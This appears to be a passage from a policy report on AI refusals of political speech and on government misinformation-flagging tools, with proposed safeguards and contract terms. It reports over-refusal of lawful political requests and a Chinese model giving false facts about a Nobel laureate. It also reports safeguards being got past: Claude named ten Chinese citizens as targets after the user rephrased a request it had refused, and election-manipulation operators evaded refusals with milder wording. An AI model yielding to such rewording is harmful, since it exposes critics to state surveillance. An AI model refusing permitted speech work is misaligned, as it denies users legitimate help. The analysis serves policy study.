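The people whose posts a ministry might flag also use these models, and the models sometimes refuse their requests. For its report *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content moderation decisions, tested ten models in March 2026 by asking for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of these (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, while the other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them. On average, the models refused 34 per cent of requests about the restrictive group and 14 per cent of those about the permissive group.

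The averages conceal large differences, as the results for eight of the models show.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The Board sent every request in English from an internet address in Australia, where none of the five countries' laws apply. Gemini 3 Pro nevertheless cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy when it refused to write a flyer about the king. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make a flyer about Turkey's president on the grounds that it did not target world leaders "regardless of country", but it produced all five flyers that the Board requested about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. Developers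 therefore can't rely on a model's own explanation of why it refuses a request.

Caution could be reasonable in some of these cases, since a protest flyer can put its author in prison in Thailand. But the model could have written the flyer and included a warning. The Board doesn't claim to know why the models refused. Restrictive laws may have influenced them through training data, as Chinese state media appears to have done, or developers may have trained them to avoid sensitive subjects. Local law doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since Taiwan protects political speech well but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places.

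### The same request about another country

The Oversight Board compared countries that differ in many ways besides their laws. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as writing a statement or organising a petition. Each request had three versions, identical except for the names of the cities and the government: one set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in an invented place. If a model refuses only the version set in China, neither the task nor general caution can explain the refusal.

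Four models developed in China (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) together refused 86 per cent of requests set in China, 24 per cent of the same requests set in a foreign democracy and 28.5 per cent of those set in an invented place. Kimi supplied a detailed plan when asked for help with a lawful petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese, it refused and referred the user to official channels. Four American models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) refused 23 per cent of the Chinese versions and almost none of the others.

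The Chinese models in the experiment refused 60 per cent of requests that involved organising other people, compared with 33 per cent of those that only expressed a political opinion. They refused even requests to organise support for the government 54 per cent of the time. Earlier research found a similar pattern in China's censorship of social media, which was harsher on posts that could bring people together than on criticism alone. But the models also refused 42 per cent of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone, so they were less selective than that research would predict.

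Liu and colleagues then tested whether the Chinese models could tell criticism from organisation by asking them to sort the same requests instead of helping with them. Three models sorted every request without refusing, and they correctly identified 95 per cent of those that involved criticism but no organising. So these models could make the distinction but did not act on it when they refused to help. The models in Hall's coding tests may have had a similar problem, but he did not test for it.

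### Why refusal rates can mislead

Adding up refusals across whole groups of models gives a much less clear picture. Liu and colleagues also asked whether the Chinese models were especially likely to refuse harmful political requests, or refused harmful requests of all kinds more often. They compared 58 political requests with 58 other harmful requests of similar severity and calculated

$$D = (R_{\text{China, political}} - R_{\text{China, other}}) - (R_{\text{US, political}} - R_{\text{US, other}})$$

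where each $R$ is a refusal rate. A positive $D$ means that the gap between political and other requests is larger for Chinese models. The result was 18.4 percentage points, which looks substantial. But there are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and about a quarter of them would produce a gap at least that large. When the team left out GPT-4o and Gemini, $D$ fell to −0.9. A headline about Chinese and American models in general could therefore depend on which two American models the researchers had picked.

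Counting refusals also misses models that withhold help without refusing. When the team repeated the experiment in Chinese, 23 per cent of the Chinese models' political answers were evasive, compared with 2 per cent in English. The models sent users to official channels or qualified their help so heavily that it was little use. Other models give false answers. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models from 2023 and 2025 about Chinese politics. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. For a fact-checking tool, this is worse than a refusal, because the tool could flag a true statement about Liu as false.

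Even an accurate refusal rate doesn't show whether a model can tell harmful requests from legitimate ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer tests two models on 100 requests to find critics for arrest and 100 requests to find rumours so that officials can answer them. Model A refuses 90 of each. Model B refuses 80 of the requests about arrests and 5 of the requests about rumours. Model A would score higher on a test like Hall's, which contains only authoritarian requests. But Model A doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of request, and it would refuse to help nearly every ministry that wanted to find and answer rumours during a run on the banks.

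Some real results hint at the same problem. Grok 4 Fast never refused the Oversight Board's requests for flyers and poems, and Grok 4 complied with half of Hall's direct requests. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59 per cent of the Board's requests about restrictive countries, and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all of Hall's direct requests. The Board and Hall tested different versions of the models, so the comparison is rough. Still, the tests may partly reflect each developer's general caution about politics, which hinders protesters as well as ministries.

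None of these tests gave models both a harmless and a harmful version of a ministry's request for a flagging tool, differing only in the definition, the reference source or the consequence. Liu and colleagues' method would suit that experiment well. The results would need regular updating, because developers have released newer models since Hall, Hussain and the Oversight Board ran their tests in the spring of 2026.

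### What a request reveals about the customer

A customer who shares enough of a tool gives the model a lot of information about it. The tool's definition of misinformation shows whether criticism counts. The list of categories may include one such as "Criticism of Russian healthcare", which comes from the Russian regulator's list. The attached reference source may consist entirely of the ministry's press releases. A database may have a column for the author's home address, which officials do not need if they only want to reply in public. Hall's software contained clues like these, but the models usually did the work anyway.

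The customer's identity is much harder to establish. Anyone can claim to work for a health ministry, and an official can claim to be a student. OpenAI's investigators could look at whole accounts and still could not always confirm who a user worked for. A model may have only the conversation to go on.

A customer can also split the work across conversations. A contractor might ask for a program to collect public posts, then ask for a classifier in a separate conversation, and each request would look like ordinary programming. A model without memory of earlier conversations can't connect the two. The developer might connect them by reviewing the account, but not if the contractor's staff use several accounts or finish the work on a downloaded model.

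Once the tool is running, the model may get even less information. For each post, it might receive the driver's words, a ministry announcement and an instruction to decide whether the two conflict. That text would be the same whether the ministry planned to publish its invoices or send the police. A newspaper checking the driver's claim might send almost the same text, so a model that refused such requests would also have to refuse journalists.

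Hall sets out the argument that a single request can describe either legitimate administration or repression, "depending entirely on context the model cannot see". This is true when a tool sends the model one post at a time, but it does not excuse the models in his coding tests, which had the context. When the context is missing, a model can ask what will happen to the flagged posts and their authors. The official might lie, and the model could not check the answer, but an official who believes that the arrests are lawful may see no reason to hide them.

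## Arguments for refusing, for helping, and for helping on conditions

Even if the official answers honestly, the developer and the model have to decide whether to refuse, help, or help only if the arrangement meets certain conditions.

### The case for refusing

Among the large developers, Anthropic comes closest to this position with its ban on identifying content to censor for a government. OpenAI has a related worry. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) warns of "totalitarianism with AI characteristics", in which AI serves to watch and censor people and to control their public and private lives. The argument for refusing runs as follows:

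1. The ministry is a party to the dispute over whether a post about it is true.
2. The tool checks posts against the ministry's account of the facts, so its verdicts repeat that account.
3. The developer cannot see what officials do with a flag.
4. If officials misuse the flags, their critics suffer, and the harm is hard to undo.
5. A developer should not supply a tool that could do serious harm which the developer can neither see nor undo.

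The ministry is a party to the dispute about its ambulances, so under the own-cause principle it should not give a binding verdict. It may still give its side, just as a company accused online can search for the accusation and reply. The principle therefore counts against tools that lead to removal or punishment, but hardly at all against a tool that leads only to a public reply.

The tool does repeat the ministry's account in the usual set-up. A developer could insist that it also use auditors' reports and court files, but the ministry might drop those sources after signing the contract.

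Developers can see more than the argument assumes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes surveillance projects that the company found among its users. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was building a platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf, while the project was still a pilot. In another case, a police academy student in China had Claude name ten private citizens as targets for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or close monitoring. A developer that runs the model can sometimes read such plans, but it can't see whether the police then visited the ten people, or anything a customer does after moving to a downloaded model.

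The evidence of harm to critics is strong. The man who complained on Facebook about screening at Bangkok's airport spent 12 days in custody, which a later acquittal could not undo. Falsehoods can also do permanent harm, since a voter who believes the wrong polling date may lose her vote. But a ministry without the tool can still publish the right date, while a jailed critic can do very little to protect himself. Refusing does have a drawback, because the ministry will answer some rumours later than it would with the tool.

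The last premise would rule out too much, because officials can also find critics with a search engine and list them in a spreadsheet, and few people would want spreadsheet makers to turn ministries away. A supporter of refusal could reply that a spreadsheet doesn't pick out the posts to punish. That reply works for tools that lead to removals or arrests, but not for one that tells a pension office what people wrongly believe. The argument therefore justifies refusing many requests, but not all.

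### The case for helping

India's Solicitor General made part of this case when he argued that somebody had to detect the fakery online. The full argument has four premises:

1. Some falsehoods about government injure people, and quick correction reduces the injury.
2. Officials often have the facts first.
3. If a careful developer refuses, the ministry will go to a less careful one.
4. A private company should not overrule an elected government and its courts.

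Misinformation about the government can harm people. A false report that the state has cancelled a benefit, for example, could stop people from claiming it. Foreign influence operations can also do harm, and Malaysia is now investigating one.

### Malaysia's request to Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had removed an account used to run a commercial platform for manipulating elections, aimed mainly at Malaysia. The platform managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X and a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse. Its operators used census and electoral data to target voters in all 222 constituencies, exploiting divisions over race, religion and royalty. They also produced dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups. Anthropic found no evidence that the campaign had spread to real communities. It linked the platform to a technology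 company in Istanbul, which denies the accusation and attributes it to a similarity of names, according to DonanımHaber's *Anthropic’ten Türk şirketine seçim manipülasyonu suçlaması*.

Malaysian politicians called for a joint investigation and stronger laws (The Straits Times, *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA*, 2026). In a written reply to parliament dated 17 November, the communications regulator said it was asking Anthropic for clarification to have enough information before acting (Marketing-Interactive, *MCMC presses Anthropic over alleged Malaysia election manipulation*). Six days later, the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, told parliament that the regulator was still waiting for a response and had made no further progress. An opposition member complained that she had given the same answer on 11 November (Morden, *No progress in AI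 political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response*, 2026).

Malaysia has a legitimate interest in finding out who ran this operation and who paid for it. The regulator asked for evidence, not a tool to search citizens' posts. It doesn't need to decide whether any post was false, because the accounts themselves were fake. Anthropic has already published some of the operation's web domains, hosting addresses and account names, and could explain how it connected them without revealing anything about ordinary critics of the government.

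Other details are reasons for caution. The operators presented their platform as counter-disinformation software and sought a contract with the same regulator, though Anthropic found no evidence that they got one. Anthropic also saw a request for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. Nothing published shows that he or his government knew about it. Still, the regulator would be investigating an operation that tried to help the sitting prime minister, and it already sends platforms thousands of removal requests. Anthropic should answer the regulator's questions about the operators, but withhold data on real people who only shared the material. It could also publish as much of its answer as possible, so that the opposition could check how the regulator used it.

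### Officials who have the facts

A pension office knows before anyone else whether it has paid this month's pensions. Government offices are also the first to know facts that embarrass them, such as a health ministry's overpayment for ambulances. Officials who have the facts early have a reason to publish them, and they can do that without a list of flagged posts.

A supporter of helping could reply that officials first have to know which rumours are spreading. Thailand's centre found nearly all the messages it needed to verify through monitoring rather than reports from the public, so monitoring does find rumours that officials would otherwise miss. But a list of rumours without authors' names could give officials most of that benefit.

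### "Someone else will supply it"

Customers find other suppliers. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said some had moved to open-source models after the company's safeguards or bans made Claude too much trouble, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). OpenAI took a Pentagon contract when Anthropic refused the department's terms.

But the argument needs more than a willing replacement. Let $q$ be the chance that the ministry finds another supplier, and let $k$ be the harm the other tool would do, as a multiple of the harm this developer's tool would have done. Refusing reduces the expected harm if

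$$q \times k < 1$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ministry has an 80 per cent chance of finding a replacement. If the replacement does half as much harm, refusing cuts the expected harm to 40 per cent of what helping would cause. If it does one and a half times as much, refusing raises the expected harm to 120 per cent. A full comparison would also count the rumours that officials fail to correct.

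It is hard to say in general whether a less careful supplier would do more harm. Its tool might wrongly flag more posts and have no human review. But if the ministry wants to find its critics, a weaker model will miss more of them and need more staff. Klein told Axios that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient rather than changing whom governments target. One religious affairs office in China had replaced many teams of analysts with a single office. If good AI saves a repressive agency that much work, withholding it should hinder the agency.

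In Mali, a consultant probably working with the state intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but Claude had already done much of the engineering. The platform runs on local models, and the ban did not stop its deployment. The case shows that a late ban may achieve little, but we can't tell from it whether refusing at the start would have slowed the consultant down.

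A developer may also refuse because it doesn't want to take part, even if it fully expects a competitor to agree. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of the Pentagon's demand, "We cannot in good conscience accede to their request" (OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026)).

### Private companies and elected governments

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued for deference to government. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says ‘Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.’ Which Government?* quotes him as saying in March 2026, "The government is supposed to be more powerful than private companies." Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Hall, who presents this side without fully adopting it, fears that companies could displace the laws and elections that already govern officials. That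 worry is reasonable because nobody elected the managers of an AI company, and they may badly misjudge another country's politics.

*Gizmodo*'s headline raises the question of which government a developer should defer to. The case for deferring to elected governments doesn't apply to Myanmar's army. Even in a democracy, the government and the courts may disagree. India's Supreme Court suspended the government's fact-check unit a day after the government set it up. A developer that kept deferring to the elected government after that would have been defying the court.

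Altman limited his own deference to government by promising that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because "it violates the Constitution" (Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026)). Anthropic, quoted in the LessWrong post *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines*, gave a different reason for refusing legal uses: some surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. American agencies, for example, can buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. The same reasoning applies to fake-news laws. In Thailand, the police acted on only a tiny fraction of the shares of supposed fake news. A law that officials could rarely enforce becomes much harsher when software can list every breach.

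Refusing to sell a ministry the tool is also different from overruling it, because the ministry can still publish its records, hire staff or go to another company. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) draws the same distinction from Judge Lin's ruling: the customer may reject the vendor's terms and the vendor may refuse the customer's demands, but the government may not punish the refusal. The appeals court in Washington worried more about dependence. Judge Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down and causing military operations to fail (*US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, Defense News, 2026). A ministry of information faces no comparable danger if it loses a flagging tool.

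The argument that other suppliers could provide the tool weakens the argument that refusing is undemocratic. If the ministry can easily buy the tool elsewhere, one company's refusal doesn't overrule the government. If it can't, the refusal may matter to democracy, but it also prevents whatever harm the tool would have done. Someone who wants the developer to help can't rely fully on both arguments for the same request.

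### The case for conditions

Hall thinks both sides are partly right, and wants democratic, regulatory and contractual rules for when a model should act on what it notices. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, who studies free speech policy at a think tank at Vanderbilt University, accepts that governments should tackle the real harms of AI but warns of "censorship masked as safety" (Calvet-Bademunt (2026), in *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics*). OpenAI followed a conditional approach with the Pentagon. It kept control over how it deployed its models and had staff with security clearances work alongside officials, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. Applied to a flagging tool, the argument is:

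1. The risk depends on the subject: whether the posts are about officials' own conduct, and whether outsiders can check them.
2. It depends on the consequence: a public reply usually does much less harm than a removal or an arrest.
3. It depends on independent control: whether somebody the ministry cannot overrule can correct its mistakes.
4. The developer can find out these three things before it helps, and can stop helping if they change.

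Thailand's Anti-Fake News Centre did well on scams and health products but worse on stories that threatened the government's reputation, which suggests that subject matter affects how well flagging works. The consequences of a flag probably matter most. An independent reviewer can make a wrongful arrest less likely, but jailing someone for an honest mistake about ambulance prices would still be wrong. Even a label can do damage, as when Indonesian police stamped "hoax" on a mother's complaint.

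To judge what could happen to the author of a flagged post, a developer has to look beyond fake-news laws. In a study of 12 countries and regions, Calvet-Bademunt and his colleagues found that governments often control what AI models can say through older laws, such as those on national security or anti-state propaganda. They studied chatbots' answers, but a prosecutor could also use these kinds of laws against the post's author.

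The argument for helping on conditions is weakest where it assumes that the developer can find out what it needs to know and stop in time. A condition doesn't protect anyone if the customer can delete it or talk the model out of it. Malian law requires a court order before anyone discloses certain surveillance records, but according to Anthropic, the consultant had the warrant requirement removed from the part of the platform that writes dossiers on phone users. The operators of the Malaysian platform responded to some of Claude's refusals by agreeing on milder wording and continuing.

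Supporters of conditions can reply that a developer should rely only on conditions it can check itself. If it can't find out whether the police will receive the flags, it should assume they will wherever the law lets them prosecute people for flagged statements. This would turn many conditional offers into refusals. Conditions also let the ministry advertise that a careful company approved its tool. The developer should accept that risk only if it is willing to withdraw publicly.

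### Six requests, from easier to harder

The table applies the three positions to six requests. The developer can ask for documents before it agrees. The model usually has only the conversation, but it can do part of a task and leave out the rest.

| Request | Refusing | Helping | Helping on conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| False polling dates, for an independent election commission | Developer makes an exception. Model compares dates and nothing else. | Developer supplies the tool. Model also drafts removal requests. | Developer supplies it for public replies. Model ignores claims about the commission's honesty. |
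| Fake accounts posing as a ministry | Developer declines to scan accounts. Model helps the ministry publish a list of its real ones. | Developer supplies the tool. Model finds the accounts and drafts reports to platforms. | Developer supplies it for accounts that deceive people. Model leaves out parody. |
| Vaccine rumours | Developer declines. Model helps write public health information. | Developer supplies the tool. Model flags posts that contradict official advice. | Developer requires outside medical evidence. Model leaves out complaints about the ministry. |
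| Summaries of public complaints | Developer allows only complaints that people sent to the ministry. Model removes names. | Developer supplies the tool. Model includes names if officials want to reply. | Developer allows totals by topic. Model removes names and merges small groups. |
| "False claims about police conduct" | Developer declines. Model helps the police publish evidence. | Developer supplies the tool. Model checks posts against police records. | Developer declines unless an independent body runs the tool. Model helps answer individual claims. |
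| A list of repeat authors | Both decline. | Developer supplies it where the law allows. Model compiles the list. | Both decline, except for networks of fake accounts. |

An independent election commission has little reason to lie about the polling date, and anyone can check the date against the official notice. The argument for refusing is weak here because the commission has no side to defend. A state could probably justify removing false dates to protect people's right to vote. But Anthropic's censorship clause has no exception for such removals, so the commission would be safer using Claude only to find posts with false dates and reply to them. This conclusion would change if the governing party could dismiss the commissioners, or if the commission asked the tool to look for claims that the vote was rigged.

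The ministry knows which accounts belong to it, so a platform can check whether an account is fake without judging whether its posts are true. If an account with the ministry's logo collects pensioners' bank details, the platform should remove it quickly, and can do so under its own rules on impersonation. A comedian may use the same logo for a parody, so the platform should decide based on whether ordinary readers would take the account for the real ministry.

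Doctors outside the government can check whether a vaccine causes infertility, but they can't easily check whether the ministry turned down a shipment of doses, a story that Thailand's centre labelled false on the word of the foreign ministry. Posts about personal experience need separate treatment. "My arm went numb after the injection" may describe a coincidence or an early sign of a real side effect, and a health ministry should want to hear about it. Those who favour helping on conditions would refuse if the ministry's own announcements were the only evidence, or if the names of people who wrote the posts went to the police.

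Summarizing complaints doesn't require judging whether they are true, and it could help a ministry fix what people are complaining about. But the tool is designed to collect criticism. Anthropic found that users linked to Chinese police and security bodies had identified people likely to file official grievances, so that officials could intercept them first. In another operation, a probable government contractor had Claude score posts and news by political sensitivity. The risk from a summary depends on whether an official could use it to identify a person. A summary reporting 4,000 complaints about late pensions across a province carries little of this risk, but a line about three complaints from one village may identify the people who complained almost as well as their names would.

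When someone makes a claim about police conduct, the police hold the camera footage, decide what to release and can arrest the author. The only other evidence may be a witness's account. A tool that relied on police records would therefore flag many true complaints that the police had rejected. The best reason to help is that a false report of a police killing can start a riot. But the police can answer such a report by releasing the footage, and a model can help them write a statement without searching anyone's posts. The developer could reasonably agree to help if an independent complaints body with a legal right to the footage ran the tool and kept the authors' names from the police.

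A list of repeatedly flagged authors does nothing to correct a rumour, and it can single out persistent critics who have never posted a falsehood, because small error rates add up over many posts. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 2 per cent of accurate posts, each independently of the others, and the ministry lists everyone with at least three flags in a year. A critic who writes 200 accurate posts about the ministry has a 76 per cent chance of being listed, while someone who writes ten has less than a 0.1 per cent chance.

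States already make lists like this. Anthropic found that a unit associated with Iran's security agencies had used Claude in an analysis of 155,216 tweets, and the analysis named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The developer can't rely on the model alone to handle such requests. Claude first refused to name the ten Chinese citizens, then named them after the user rephrased the request.

The answer could change if the apparent authors were not separate people. The 1,000 accounts aimed at Malaysian voters belonged to one platform, and investigators could establish that from shared servers and software without judging any posts.

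## Technical and contractual safeguards

A developer that wants to help the ministry only under certain conditions has to build those conditions into its software or write them into the contract. Companies that sell filtering and monitoring equipment to governments have faced this problem for years, so AI developers can adopt some of their rules and learn from what went wrong.

### Rules that already exist

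The UN adopted its Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. Many later rules for companies build on them, although they are not a treaty. Under them, a company should publicly commit to respecting human rights, look for harm its products might cause (*human rights due diligence*), and help to put right any harm it causes or contributes to. It should also try to reduce harm that it is linked to only through a customer. The Oversight Board applies this last duty to developers whose clients build products on their models. On that view, a developer couldn't ignore the ambulance driver's arrest just because the ministry wrote the prompt.

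In September 2020 the US State Department turned these principles into advice for companies that sell products with surveillance capabilities to foreign governments. The advice is voluntary, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US State Department issues guidance on implementing UN Guiding Principles* (2020). Ropes & Gray's *US State Department Issues Human Rights Compliance Guidance* (2020), a law firm's summary, explains that it covers data analytics and internet monitoring even when the maker did not intend the product for surveillance, so it would cover a flagging tool. The department listed warning signs for sellers, such as laws that unduly restrict expression, a lack of independent courts, close ties between the customer and the security services, and indications that the named customer won't be the only user. One warning sign need not rule out a sale, but nearly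 all of them would apply to a ministry in Myanmar.

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) is an alliance of technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics. Under its *Implementation Guidelines*, member companies that receive a government demand ask for it in writing, with its legal basis and the name, title and signature of the responsible official. They interpret demands narrowly, challenge some in court, and tell users when they have removed something for a government. They also promise not to make voluntary agreements that require them to limit users' expression in ways that conflict with GNI's principles. This promise is the most relevant to the ministry's request, because no law forces a developer to sell a flagging tool. But GNI's rules on notice and complaints protect a company's own users, and the driver has never used the developer's model. An AI developer would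 have to extend these rules to people whose posts its model analyzes.

### Limits on what the tool can flag

A ministry that defines misinformation for itself can stretch the definition to cover criticism. The developer can prevent this by limiting the tool to a closed list of claim types. For the pension rumour, the list might contain only claims about the amount, date and payment of state pensions. It would cover "The treasury can't pay this month's pensions" but not the ambulance post or "The pensions minister is a disgrace". The State Department similarly advised sellers to consider removing certain capabilities before a sale.

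The developer has to keep the list in its own software, because the ministry could rewrite a list kept in a prompt. The developer can then check the list at any time, and so can outsiders if it publishes the list. A determined customer would ask for one reasonable-sounding addition after another, such as "prices that public bodies pay", until the list covered the ambulances. To slow these additions, the developer could adapt GNI's rule and consider one only if a named official signs and explains the request.

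Even with a good list, the tool may flag a true report because the ministry denies it. To prevent this, the developer can have the tool mark a claim as false only when a source outside the ministry's control also contradicts it. In the earlier invented example, 1,000 posts contradicted the ministry and 200 of them were right. Suppose outside sources contradict 500 of the 800 false posts and ten of the 200 true ones by mistake. The tool would then flag 510 posts, and its precision would rise from 80 to 98 per cent. It would also miss 300 falsehoods, which is acceptable if flags can hurt people but a serious drawback during a run on the banks.

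Ten newspapers that print a ministry's denial count as one source if none of them has seen the disputed invoices. The developer should look for sources with their own access to the facts, such as the banks that pay out pensions, an auditor or a court. An outside researcher can check these sources by tracing where each one got its information. But a government could replace the auditor with a loyal one, and the tool would keep treating the audit office as independent.

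A bare verdict of "false" also makes weak evidence look strong. The tool could instead show the evidence, who controls it and how much is missing. For the ambulance post, it might report: "The ministry denies the price, but it is a party to this dispute. We found no invoice or audit. There is not enough evidence to reach a verdict." Anyone who sees the full output can judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. However, the ministry's own software could discard the explanation and list every post the tool had not confirmed as true, including the driver's.

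### Tests by outsiders

Instead of letting officials grade the tool, the developer could ask independent fact-checkers to judge a random sample of flagged posts, mixed with unflagged ones so that they don't know what the tool decided. The sample need not be large. The margin of error for the tool's precision is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of flagged posts in the sample and $p$ is the share of them that really are false. If fact-checkers find that 160 of 200 flagged posts are false, the precision is 80 per cent, give or take 5.5 percentage points. At the $7.50 that Niwa's team spent on each claim, checking those 200 would cost $1,500. Two people should judge each post, since professionals often disagree.

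A ministry could undermine this by insisting on fact-checkers it likes or withholding documents from others. A fake-news law alone may undermine it, because a local fact-checker who rated the ambulance post true could face the same charge as the driver. Fact-checkers abroad would be safer but would know less about what an ambulance costs.

A random sample might also contain very few posts about official misconduct, so the tool needs a second test that consists of them. Testers could collect statements that embarrassed the government and later proved true, using court judgments, audits and official admissions. The *Guardian* journalist's posts that a British army presentation classed as "malinformation" would qualify. The testers would then add true statements that embarrass nobody, and calculate

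$$\text{bias} = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{true, embarrassing}) - P(\text{flag} \mid \text{true, harmless})$$

Each $P$ is the share of that group that the tool flags. If it flags 15 of 100 embarrassing statements and 2 of 100 harmless ones, the bias is 13 percentage points, and the developer should not release the tool. Even a tool that flags none of 100 statements could have a true error rate of about 3 per cent.

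Old scandals make the test too easy because a search will now find the truth about them. Testers would learn more from findings that an auditor is about to publish, because the ministry's denial may still be the only information online. The developer or an auditor can run this test, but a customer who recognised the test statements could tell the tool to let them through, or could change the reference source the day after the test. Testers should therefore mix the statements into the ordinary stream of posts, without warning and more than once.

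### Names and records

To keep the tool from being used to find critics, the developer can remove account names, links and locations before the posts reach the model. The developer can also have the tool paraphrase claims, because an official could find the author of an exact quotation with a search engine. The tool could also report only claims made by at least, say, 50 accounts. A rumour big enough to cause a bank run would easily pass that threshold, but a driver who was the first to mention the ambulances would not show up in the reports.

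If the ministry collects the posts itself, it already has the names and can match them to the tool's output. To prevent this, the developer or an independent contractor would have to collect the posts and pass on only the summaries. The developer could then check what the ministry receives, but it couldn't stop an official from reading social media and writing down names.

Outsiders also need a complete log, which the Russian, Chinese and British agencies never published, to work out what share of the flags was right. It should record every flag together with the definition, sources and threshold in force at the time. To stop officials from editing it later, the developer can use a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a text and that changes if anyone alters a single letter. Each fingerprint includes the one before it:

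$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the newest log entry, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous fingerprint and $H$ is the function that calculates fingerprints. If an official deletes an entry from March, every fingerprint from that entry onward changes. An auditor who receives the latest fingerprint each day can detect the deletion by recalculating the chain.

The chain can't reveal activity that was never logged, so a ministry could search for critics with a second tool that keeps no log. The log is also a collection of posts that annoyed the government, which makes it useful to the police. Someone outside the ministry should therefore hold it, preferably in another country and without the authors' names.

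### What the contract can add

Software can't control what officials do after they read the output, so the developer needs a contract as well.

| Term | Failure it addresses | Who can check it | How a customer could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined purpose | Officials use a tool for correcting rumours to study critics | The developer, from the settings and requests | Describe every search as rumour correction |
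| Ban on use for removal or prosecution | Flags reach platforms or the police | Platforms and defence lawyers, if they learn where a complaint began | Have an official "find" the same post by hand |
| Published criteria | Officials quietly widen the definition | Anyone | Publish vague criteria |
| Notice and appeal | Authors never learn of a mistake | Authors | Appoint a friendly reviewer, or frighten authors out of appealing |
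| Outside audit | The developer sees only part of the system | The auditor | Withhold files as state secrets |
| Suspension rights | The developer finds misuse but has to keep serving the customer | The developer | Prepare a replacement first, or threaten the developer |
| Terms that bind resellers | A contractor passes the tool or its output to somebody else | The developer, if it may inspect the reseller's records | Buy through a chain of companies |

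Notice and appeal conflict with the rule against collecting names, because a ministry can't notify an author it can't identify. Authors may also feel threatened by a ministry's letter about their post. The ministry could avoid both problems by publishing each claim it has answered, so that authors can recognise their own and complain to an independent reviewer. If a post might be removed, the platform should notify the author, since it already has the account. GNI's members promise to give the reason for a removal and to say on whose authority they acted.

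The audit schedule has to match the length of the contract. Independent assessors examine GNI's members every two years, and GNI's board then decides whether each company is making a good-faith effort. A two-year cycle may suit a large company's general policies, but Britain's contract for a "Counter-Disinformation Platform" ran for one year, so it could have started and finished between two assessments.

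A developer's right to suspend access should not depend on proof of misuse, which it can rarely get. Anthropic's policy lets the company limit or end a user's access if it suspects a violation, though a government with a tailored contract might negotiate a weaker term. The State Department advised sellers to reserve the right to end a contract if they find, "in [their] sole discretion", evidence of misuse, and to disable a product while they investigate a serious and credible complaint. A careful ministry might reasonably object that it could lose the tool during a bank run. To prepare for that, it should have staff who can look for rumours without the tool.

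The department also asked sellers to make resellers carry out their own human rights checks. GNI's rule is weaker, requiring only that members use their "best efforts" to have partners and distributors they do not control follow the principles. Best efforts are not enough for a flagging tool, because a ministry can go to a reseller after a developer refuses it.

### A sample clause

A developer could offer the ministry these terms for its pension problem:

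A contract for an AI tool that flags misinformation could allow a ministry to use it only to find claims about the amount, date or payment of state pensions, and only to answer them in public. The ministry would agree not to use the tool's output to identify an author or to have any statement removed, blocked, officially corrected or punished, and not to give the output to anyone who might do so. If a law required the ministry to do any of these things, it would have to tell the developer before using the tool, and the developer could withdraw. The tool would mark a claim "contradicted" only on evidence from a body that the ministry does not control. The ministry would publish the contract terms and every claim it answers, and an independent reviewer would hear complaints and could require the ministry to correct a reply. An auditor whom the developer chooses could inspect the settings and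 logs without notice, and the developer could suspend access while it investigates a credible complaint. Contractors and resellers would have to accept the same terms in writing.

The terms work well for the two posts in the running example. The ministry could find the rumour, confirm with the banks that the money had arrived, and publish the proof. The tool would ignore the ambulance post because it has nothing to do with pensions. The terms would also still work under a law like Malaysia's Anti-Fake News Act, which punished news that was "wholly or partly false", because term 2 protects false statements as well as true ones.

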